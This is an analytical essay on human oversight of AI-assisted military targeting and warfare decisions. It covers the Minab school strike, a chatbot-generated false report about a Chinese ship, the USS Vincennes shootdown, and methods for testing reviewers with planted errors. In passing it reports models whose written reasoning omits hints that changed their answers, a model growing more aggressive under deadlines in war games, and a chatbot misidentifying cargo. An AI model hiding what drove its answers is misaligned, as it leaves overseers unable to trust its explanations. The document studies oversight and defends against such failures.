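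### What AI had to do with it

Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Its sources said some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to spot old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the military's data or any gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

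*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the opposing account. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said that the base was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They thought software might even have prevented the strike, because a closer comparison of satellite images or an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school.

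Reports also differ on the role of Claude, which was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Albergotti, it scanned and summarised documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* finds that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

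The two main accounts are compatible. People made the entry and failed to correct it, and the same mistake could have killed the children in a war without AI. But some of the people who might have checked the entry apparently thought software was doing it. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because it came later and drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, including some involved in the inquiry. It still depends on what staff believed at the time, and the public can't read their interviews.

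Palantir's later change to Maven might have saved the school, depending on which records the software can search when it rechecks a target. If it reread only the target database, it would find a naval facility every time. It might find the school if it could also search the 2019 note, recent pictures or public records, such as the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps, which would take little time even for 1,000 targets. Public maps have errors too, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a school, so if a map shows a school at a target, a person should check the site rather than the software removing the target automatically.

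### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the same war. The report claimed, wrongly, that parts for a nuclear weapons programme were on board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN relied on four unnamed sources for the whole account, and the Pentagon has not commented on it.

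The error began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

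Commanders planned to intercept the ship because of the report. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the interception.

Some important details are missing. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The chatbot may have misread a real item on the manifest, although many headlines call the mistake a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot invented something. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Boarding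 the ship would have caused a serious quarrel, and the boarding party would have found no nuclear components.

The standard format probably made the error harder to notice. An officer reading a chatbot's answer on a screen may remember that chatbots make things up, but the same sentence in an official report looks like the judgement of a trained analyst. The secret intercepts would also make the report more convincing, although a reader couldn't tell whether they supported the nuclear claim or only showed where the ship was.

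People both passed on the error and caught it. The analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion, commanders accepted the analyst's report, and other officials then did the check that should have come first. We don't know what prompted them to check. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that no information is available on which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The claim was dramatic, and a mistake would have involved China, so the officials had strong reasons to be careful. An officer approving one more naval building on a list of 1,000 has much less reason to investigate.

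We can therefore learn little from the rescue about how often people catch such errors, and errors that nobody caught may never have become news. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets.

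The two cases call for different checks. With the ship, the original evidence was apparently good enough to expose the mistake, so somebody only had to recheck it. In Minab, the record in the target database was wrong, so an officer who rechecked it would have become more confident that she was attacking a base.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Armies often respond to mistakes by requiring another person to sign off. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 30 per cent of the errors that got past the first, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent get through. If both rely on the same bad source and miss the same errors, 30 per cent get through, the same as with one reviewer.

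Most pairs fall somewhere between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same ones), then:

share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, 19.5 per cent of errors get through, about twice as many as with independent reviewers.

Adding reviewers doesn't help when the file contains no sign of the mistake. Suppose an army has 100 wrong targets, and the files for 20 of them, like the entry for Minab, contain no such sign (the figures are invented). A careful reader catches 70 of the other 80. Each further reader has the same chance of catching each of those 80, but can't catch any of the 20. Someone with a fresh source, such as new pictures, catches 70 per cent of all 100, including 14 of the 20.

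| Who checks | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| One reader of the file | 30 |
| Two readers of the file | 21 |
| Ten readers of the file | 20 |
| One reader, and one person with a fresh source | 9 |

A second person with new pictures is therefore more useful than nine extra people with the old file. The analysts, lawyers and commanders who reviewed targets before the war in Iran may all have been competent. But as long as they relied on the same database, their agreement was not much better evidence than the database entry alone.

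The same problem can arise inside a single display. Klare describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a "common operating picture". Several sensors can confirm that a building is standing in Minab without showing who uses it. If only one old entry records the building as military, that claim may still look well supported on the screen. Displaying the source and date of each claim would make this easier to notice.

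An independent check also has drawbacks. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct targets, and either can stop a strike, the army loses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent of its correct targets instead of 5. New pictures also take up drones and analysts, so it makes sense to take them first for targets near civilians and those with old files. For a building beside a town, one recent picture is worth the effort.

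### Explanations, source links and confidence scores

Designers of AI tools often try to help reviewers by adding an explanation, links to sources or a confidence score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources with 308 people who answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

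In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence. This change is easy to make, but it is useful only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

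These were mostly ordinary questions with little at stake, so the results may not carry over to intelligence analysts. But older evidence is consistent with them. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. So explanations look like the weakest of the three, and if an army buys software because it "explains itself", its officers may approve the same mistakes with more confidence.

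Source links are more promising, but they help only if they lead to the right source and somebody opens them. A link from the report on the ship to the original manifest would have let any officer do the check that stopped the operation. In the school case, a link to the target database would have led to the same wrong entry. A useful link would have led to the latest picture of the site, with its date in large print.

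People may read more into a confidence score than it measures. In the workshop strike, the software gave its label a score of 87 out of 100. If the score is well calibrated, 87 per cent of labels with that score are correct, so there was an 87 per cent chance that the trucks there on Monday night were launcher transporters. If launchers stay in one place for two days only 30 per cent of the time, the chance that they were still there on Wednesday was 0.87 × 0.3, or about 26 per cent. A commander who sees "87" beside a photograph of the workshop may think the target is almost certainly good, when it is probably bad. The display should show the picture's age beside the score, and ideally lower the score as the picture gets older.

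### Whether overseers can know what the system is doing

In April 2026, MIT Technology Review published an argument that human overseers cannot know what an AI system is doing, which would make their oversight largely an illusion. The argument is right about an important part of the problem, because nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind a large model's answer, and the model's own account of them may be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the study is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached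 its answer.

However, neither of the 2026 cases required anyone to understand a model. The officials who stopped the boarding only needed to know that the evidence did not support the chatbot's claim about the cargo. For the school, a recent photograph would have been enough. Commanders can't observe an analyst's reasoning directly either, so they ask what the evidence is and how often the analyst has been right.

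The argument is much stronger when a person has no practical way to check the answer. If a program gives a man a high score because of thousands of small patterns in his phone records, an officer can't confirm the score by looking at a photograph. She would need separate evidence about what he does, and without it her approval adds little.

Checking answers one at a time can also miss a problem with the whole list. Suppose a ranking program was trained on damage reports, and so puts warehouses that are easy to hit above launchers that are hard to find. Every target on its list may be lawful and correctly identified, and a commander could approve each one for good reasons while her campaign shifts away from launchers and towards warehouses. She could discover this without understanding the model by having a few officers draw up their own list from the original intelligence before they see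 the program's, and then asking why the two differ.

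## When the person is stressed, tired or under pressure from above

An officer can have the right information in front of her and still misread it because she is frightened or exhausted. She can also read it correctly and keep quiet because her superiors want a strike to go ahead. Rest, training and better screens may solve the problem of misreading, but they do little about pressure from superiors.

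### What stress and tiredness do

Acute stress narrows attention to whatever seems most urgent. That helps a driver who has to brake, but it is dangerous for someone who has to notice a small number at the edge of a screen. People under stress also tend to consider fewer options, settle early on one explanation and fit later evidence to it. Fear makes them more likely to settle on a threatening explanation. In the workshop strike, an aircrew under fire might mistake the washing line for camouflage netting.

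Losing sleep mainly damages sustained attention. Tired people have lapses of a few seconds in which they respond late or not at all, though they may still do fairly well on a short, interesting problem. A tired analyst could argue sensibly about a target in a meeting and then fail to notice a truck driving away at four in the morning.

The size of these effects depends on the task, the person and their training, so an army can't apply a laboratory figure directly to a battle. Researchers also can't frighten volunteers as much as a war would. But even a moderate effect would matter. If, hypothetically, stress cut a reviewer's detection rate from 70 to 50 per cent, 50 of every 100 wrong recommendations would get through instead of 30.

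### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is unusually good evidence about how people misread a machine, because he could compare what the crew said with the data the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded.

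The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of Iranian action over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used. The ship first saw combat that morning, when it began exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later the airliner took off and headed towards the ship. One of the ship's guns then jammed, and the Vincennes turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the operations room.

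The table gives times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a code that civil aircraft use | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | A supervisor announced a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
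| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, and the crew sent more warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain's air-defence adviser heard that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fired two missiles |

The airliner climbed the whole way, stayed inside its air corridor and never sent the military code. The supervisor had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground. When he selected the airliner on his console, a separate receiver began picking up signals from the distance of Bandar Abbas. The receiver didn't follow the airliner automatically, and he left it set to that distance for almost 90 seconds. He had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

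After he announced an F-14, most of the team treated the question as settled. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up.

A petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft then reported repeatedly that this one was descending and speeding up. By the end he was shouting. The adviser passed this on to Rogers as fact, although he could have seen that the altitude was rising by glancing at his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said of the men who had told him. The large screens in front of Rogers couldn't display altitude.

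Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the difference between the reports and the recordings. On their advice, he suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected, which the inquiry calls "scenario fulfillment". A simpler explanation is that the petty officer read out the distance and others took it for altitude. An aircraft reported at 12, 11, 10 and 9 would sound as if it were descending. Even so, experienced people heard reports that didn't match their own consoles, and they didn't check them.

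Their memories also changed. The ship reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet. One supervisor remembered that figure, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after a missile hit it, when it was falling into the sea.

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and not in the gun battle. Two of its crew judged the aircraft to be an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims and said they told the officer in charge, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was no threat. This seems to be good evidence that the fighting affected the Vincennes crew's judgement, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides.

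Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last false report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, hadn't answered any warnings and might have attacked from that height. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. Crist and Fogarty seem closer to the truth, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, when he had permission to shoot, so he was apparently still open to evidence that the aircraft was harmless.

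Stress was not the only cause, since Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft and was directing a gun battle for most of that time. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody had measured how tired or frightened the crew were on the day. The navy was also investigating itself. According to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the ship was in Iranian waters, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters. The ship's location affects who was to blame, but not the recorded altitudes.

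The Aegis combat system could not identify types of aircraft, so Kahn and colleagues go too far in claiming that it correctly identified an airliner. It supplied an accurate position, speed and altitude, which people had to interpret. The receiver that picked up the military code also made the first mistake easy to make. Fogarty recommended redesigning it to follow the selected aircraft, and showing altitude on the large screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators. The design changes look more useful, because they would help whoever was on duty.

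### A president in virtual reality

Nobody can study a real president during a nuclear attack, so Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation. *The Nuclear Biscuit* is named after the card that carries the president's identification codes. In the opening described by D'Agostino (2022) in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, an alarm sounds, an officer takes the "president" to a secure room, and a 15-minute countdown starts. Missiles appear to be heading for the United States. The military offers retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's institute, IFSH.

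*The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, reports that Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. They describe the work as one experiment and two controlled observations.

Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, says that two-thirds of participants launched a strike, and that people often escalated even after hearing that the warning might be false. Kütt suggested a higher share in comments to the Guardian, which ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world* reprints. He said that the great majority had chosen one of the three strikes on offer and "only very few decided not to respond". He was describing the results "so far", so the two accounts may cover different groups.

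Weiner and Kütt don't appear to have published a full account of their results, though they deposited transcripts and interviews in a data archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025). Without the sample size, we can't say how precise "two-thirds" is. If 30 people took part, the true share could plausibly be from about half to over 80 per cent.

The reported figures also don't show that stress caused the launches, because they include no comparison with people who made the same choice calmly. Someone who believes in nuclear deterrence might decide in advance to retaliate and do the same under pressure. The participants weren't presidents, and they knew that nobody would die. The study does suggest that an educated person who is put in charge and warned that the alarm may be false won't reliably show restraint.

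A separate survey experiment by Weiner is more useful for designing the procedure. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list of options included "don't launch". Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner thinks people forget in a crisis that they can refuse every option. But these people were answering a survey, so the effect seems to occur without much stress.

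She wants advisers to present not launching as prominently as any strike. The president is always allowed to wait, so the list of options ought to include waiting. Supporters of deterrence might object that presenting it so prominently would nudge a president towards letting a real attack go unanswered, but a list that contains only strikes nudges the president towards launching.

### Paying for an objection

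Most reviewers work for the people whose plans they check, and a formal right to object doesn't protect them from getting a bad assignment or a reputation for being difficult. Petrov was reprimanded even though he was right.

A simple model shows how this can silence someone who has real doubts. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *q* that a target is wrong. Objecting to a sound target costs her *C* in lost standing, and objecting to a wrong one earns her credit *B*. If she says nothing and the target is wrong, somebody finds out with probability *s*, and she suffers a penalty *D*. If she thinks only of her career, she will object when:

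*q* > *C* / (*C* + *B* + *sD*)

With the invented values *C* = 4, *B* = 1, *D* = 20 and *s* = 5 per cent, she objects only if she is more than 67 per cent sure that the target is wrong. If investigators found half of all mistakes, that threshold would fall to 27 per cent. If *C*, the harm to her from objecting to a sound target, were 1 instead of 4, the threshold would be 33 per cent, even if investigators still found only 5 per cent of mistakes. Most officers also care about killing civilians, so the real thresholds are probably lower, but the same pressures apply to them.

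Production targets make it harder to object. An officer who must clear 40 targets in a ten-hour shift has 15 minutes for each. If she spends an extra hour getting new pictures of one building, she falls four targets behind. Her commander will see the shortfall that evening, but no total will include the bad strike she prevented. The officer in Gaza whose superiors shouted for more targets was under this kind of pressure, if his account is true.

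Penalties can also push people toward one kind of error. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. After the Vincennes fired on an airliner, Fogarty recommended no punishment. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a private letter of censure, and Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. There is a good argument for leniency, because people hide honest mistakes if they expect punishment. But an officer who compared the two cases could conclude that holding fire was more dangerous for him as well as for his ship.

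People can obey harmful orders even when their careers are not at stake. In the 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram found that most volunteers gave a stranger what they had been told were painful electric shocks when an experimenter insisted. Some may have guessed that the shocks were fake. But far fewer continued to the end when two people working beside them refused, which suggests that people find it easier to object after someone else has done so openly.

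### One person or several

Requiring several people to agree gives the group another chance to catch a mistake, and makes it easier for each person to refuse once somebody else has. The benefit depends on each person forming an opinion independently. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. A commander can reduce this problem by asking the most junior person to speak first, before giving her own opinion. Each person also needs the power to stop the action. If the commander can overrule the others, they are only advisers, and she may have chosen them because they usually agree with her.

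### When one person has sole authority

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. The Republic of Agora (2025), a website that carries policy analysis, notes that the president "might" consult others before authorising the strike and sending the order. The officers who receive the order check that it came from the president, and the launch crews work together so that no one can fire alone. These checks prevent an unauthorised launch, but they are not meant to stop a frightened president from wrongly ordering a strike. Adding a third officer to every launch crew would do little to reduce that danger.

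An officer could refuse an order he believed to be illegal, but he would have minutes to decide and would probably know less than the president about the reasons for it. Checks on the warning itself are much more valuable, because officers make them before the president chooses. But they can't help when a president wants to use nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to a false alarm.

Daniel Post, who used to advise on nuclear strikes at Strategic Command, suggests in NTI's *Risky Business* that the law could limit the president's authority when time isn't critical, for example by requiring consultation. This would make a rushed decision less likely, but the president could still go ahead whatever the advice. Jordan News' *Nuclear war could end the world, is it all in our heads?* reports a stronger proposal that would require at least one other person to agree.

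Requiring a second official's consent only for the first use of nuclear weapons would remove the president's power to start a nuclear war alone and keep the ability to retaliate quickly. The usual objection to requiring consent is that the second official might be dead or out of reach when missiles are minutes away, and that an enemy might doubt whether the country would retaliate. This is a serious objection to requiring consent for retaliation, but a much weaker one for first use, when there may be hours or days to find a second official.

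### Machines don't get tired

Software doesn't panic, lose sleep or worry about promotion, which is a strong reason to use it for monitoring. A program could have watched the airliner's altitude for hours without losing concentration, and a holiday warning would not have biased it toward identifying the plane as an F-14.

But the decision to fire involved more than monitoring. Suppose a program on the Vincennes had received the correct data and a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship, ignored warnings and came within ten miles. It would have shot down the airliner even though panic played no part. A rule to spare climbing aircraft would have saved the passengers, but an attacker who knew the rule could climb to avoid being shot at. Someone has to choose between those rules, and admirals with weeks to study the recordings still disagreed about what the altitude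 implied.

Software can also respond badly to pressure, even though it doesn't feel stress. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 was cautious when there was no deadline and much more aggressive when there was one. A program may also make the same mistake on every ship that uses it, whereas the crews of the Sides and the Vincennes judged the aircraft differently.

Software on the Vincennes would have been more useful if it had compared the crew's reports with the sensor data. When the petty officer reported a dive, a large arrow on Captain Rogers's screen could have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers would still have had to decide whether to fire, but he would have known that either his crew or his display was wrong.

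## What sufficient involvement requires and how to test it

Human involvement is sufficient only if it would reliably change the outcome when the recommendation is wrong. The reviewer must have evidence of the error, notice it and act on it, and her action must take effect before the harm happens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly divides oversight into whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. An arrow on Captain Rogers's screen would have corrected one false report, but it would not have given him more time or helped him if the radar had been wrong.

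These shares multiply:

detection rate = visible × noticed × acted on × in time

If each of the four shares is 80 per cent (an invented figure), the reviewer stops only 41 per cent of wrong recommendations, although an inspector checking each stage separately might be satisfied with all four. If the file shows signs of only 20 per cent of the errors, she can stop at most 20 per cent, however alert and brave she is. An army therefore can't make up for old pictures by training reviewers more, or for a bullying commander by supplying newer pictures.

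### Seven conditions and the signs that one is missing

The failures in Minab, in Gaza, over Iraq and on the Vincennes suggest seven conditions.

| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Enough time | The typical review is shorter than a competent reviewer needs when nobody is waiting |
| Evidence independent of the recommendation | Reviewers approve without opening any source that the software hasn't already used |
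| Competence with the system and its limits | Reviewers catch few planted errors when they work without the software, or can't say when it tends to fail |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Reviewers admit in confidence to doubts they never recorded, or get worse postings after refusing |
| A workable alternative to approval | Postponed actions go ahead anyway, or stopping the system takes longer than the harm does |
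| A bearable workload | Detection falls as the queue grows or the shift goes on |
| A record of who knew what | An outsider can't tell from the file what the reviewer saw or how old it was |

Several of these signs come from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which covers software security and contains no new experiment, so armies would have to test how well the signs work in war.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor sign of their competence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects. Skills can also fade once software does most of the work. According to Liang, the Senate committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills its forces need to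 keep.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a reason when they agree with a machine as well as when they disagree. This is sensible, because approval becomes the easier choice when only refusals require a reason. Reviewers may start pasting in the same sentence each time, so somebody has to read a sample of the reasons.

Ghanem also wants reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. That works for a knee X-ray, which reviewers receive regardless of the software's result. It works less well for a target list, because an analyst who receives a file on a workshop already knows that the software selected it. Her superiors could mix in buildings that the software rejected, so that she couldn't infer the software's judgement from receiving a file.

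### What existing rules ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to putting such conditions into general law, for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public administration. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, suppliers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). The European Commission confirms that the Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could still adopt these requirements voluntarily.

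Article 14 wouldn't have saved the people in the workshop. The commander was free to refuse, she may well have taken a course on automation bias, and her radio served as a stop button. The article doesn't cover how long a reviewer has to decide, how many cases she handles or what happens to her career if she objects. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise it for requiring only awareness of automation bias, and for placing that duty on the supplier when some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. They also doubt that anyone could prove the bias in a given case, since often nobody knows what the right decision was.

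A stricter provision covers software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national law can waive this for police and border control. Separate checks help, but both people may still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways regulators could check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button", which costs little but doesn't show that anyone would press it. Researchers can also watch overseers at work and count the errors they catch, which takes money and expertise. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count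 as compliant.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits on targets, area and duration, which would reduce what a weapon's user has to foresee. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticises the latest Geneva draft for no longer limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Its example of the danger is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. Limits on area and time reduce the same danger. All else being equal, a weapon that searches ten square kilometres for five hours will encounter 50 times as many timber lorries as one that searches one square kilometre for an hour. An inspector can check these limits fairly easily, but they don't show whether the officer who set them knew what was in the area.

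American military rules come closest to requiring a real test. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, and its definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The department's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios". Its *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability, among the critical things to test. But the directive sets no minimum share of errors that an operator must catch, so a weapon could pass after a demonstration in which the software made none.

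### Planting errors

Airports have tested people this way for years. The equipment inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary suitcase and records whether the screener spots it, as *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains. An army should do this only in exercises with no connection to real weapons. Missing a fictional knife harms nobody, but if a commander fails to notice a fictional target on a live list, an aircraft may bomb whatever is there.

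A test could go like this:

1. *Settle the right answers.* A separate team picks old cases in which later investigation established the truth, and writes down the correct decision for each.
2. *Plant one error per case.* The team copies mistakes that have really happened, such as a two-day-old picture, a database entry that calls a school a naval base, or a summary that contradicts the ship's manifest. In some cases it removes a warning instead, to test for errors of omission. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a procedure for checking AI in science, also introduces a single known change, so that testers can tell exactly what a reviewer missed.
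3. *Hide the errors in ordinary work.* Most cases contain no planted error. Reviewers may know that tests take place, but not when.
4. *Add strain.* Reviewers face the same mix at a normal pace and at a wartime pace, early and late in a shift, and with a superior pressing for results.
5. *Compare the person alone, the machine alone and both.* Testers assign cases at random, and no reviewer sees the same case twice.
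6. *Follow each error to the end.* Testers record whether it would have reached the aircrew and how long it took someone to stop it. Afterwards they ask each reviewer in private which cases looked wrong.
7. *Repeat the test* whenever the software, the staff or the enemy's methods change.

The private questions show whether reviewers missed an error or noticed it but were afraid to object. If they noticed 40 of 60 errors but objected to only 25, better screens won't get them to object to the other 15.

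Strain can impair performance within minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected about 2 per cent fewer planted items after ten minutes, and then declined at an increasing rate. EU rules let screeners examine X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time. Analysts do different work, so an army can't copy that limit, but it could find its own limit by running the test over a full shift.

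An army needs the comparison in step 5 to tell whether its reviewers help or get in the way, and the difference can be large. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, having people and AI work together raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner and lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was.

Tracking errors through to the final outcome also keeps a test from overstating how much human review catches. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that neither their monitoring software nor their staff catch. It estimates that people review at most about one in a million records of what AI agents have done. At that rate, a reviewer who caught 90 per cent of the flaws in the records she saw would have almost no effect on the share missed overall.

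Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones. Some of the images that airports insert look artificial, and people are more likely to spot something when it appears often. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers miss planted errors with how often they miss the software's errors. If they miss 10 per cent of the planted errors and 30 per cent of the software's, the planted errors are too easy or of the wrong kind.

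### What sixty planted errors can show

If a team of reviewers catches all 60 planted errors, the test supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below about 5 per cent. The calculation is the one applied earlier to false alarms, where solving (1 − *m*)^60 = 0.05 gives a miss rate *m* of 4.9 per cent. Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when a test has no misses.

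| Planted errors | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 18 | 41% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If one case in 20 contains a planted error, the team needs to review 1,200 cases to see 60 errors. At half an hour per case, that is 600 hours, or a week's work for 15 people. Each person would see only four errors, and a perfect score on four proves little, as the first row of the table shows. The result therefore measures the team as a whole and could conceal one careless member. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise advises that, before judging individual screeners, airports combine a lot of data and plant many items that represent what screeners actually have to find.

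Requiring a perfect score is also harsh, because reviewers who miss only 2 per cent of errors would catch all 60 just 30 per cent of the time. The test is better used to estimate how often reviewers miss errors than to pass or fail them. Comparing groups takes even more data: to have a four-in-five chance of showing that tiredness cuts detection from 70 to 50 per cent, testers need about 90 planted errors for rested reviewers and another 90 for tired ones.

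The other 1,140 cases show how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject. The 5 per cent limit applies only to the kinds of error in the test. Reviewers who notice every old photograph, for example, may still miss a list that favours warehouses over launchers.

### Why override rates mislead

Armies may prefer to count how often reviewers reject a recommendation, because they can do it without planting anything. With the error share *p*, detection rate *d* and wrongful rejection rate *r* from the earlier review arithmetic:

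override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*r*

Here are three invented reviewers of software that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped | Correct ones stopped | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Fair | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Tosses a ten-sided die | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three override the software exactly as often as it errs, so matching rates don't prove that a reviewer is catching the errors. An override rate of zero is more informative, because a reviewer who never overrides software known to make mistakes can't be stopping any of them. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that the reviewers have given up. If commanders set a quota for refusals, reviewers can meet it by rejecting targets that nobody cares about.

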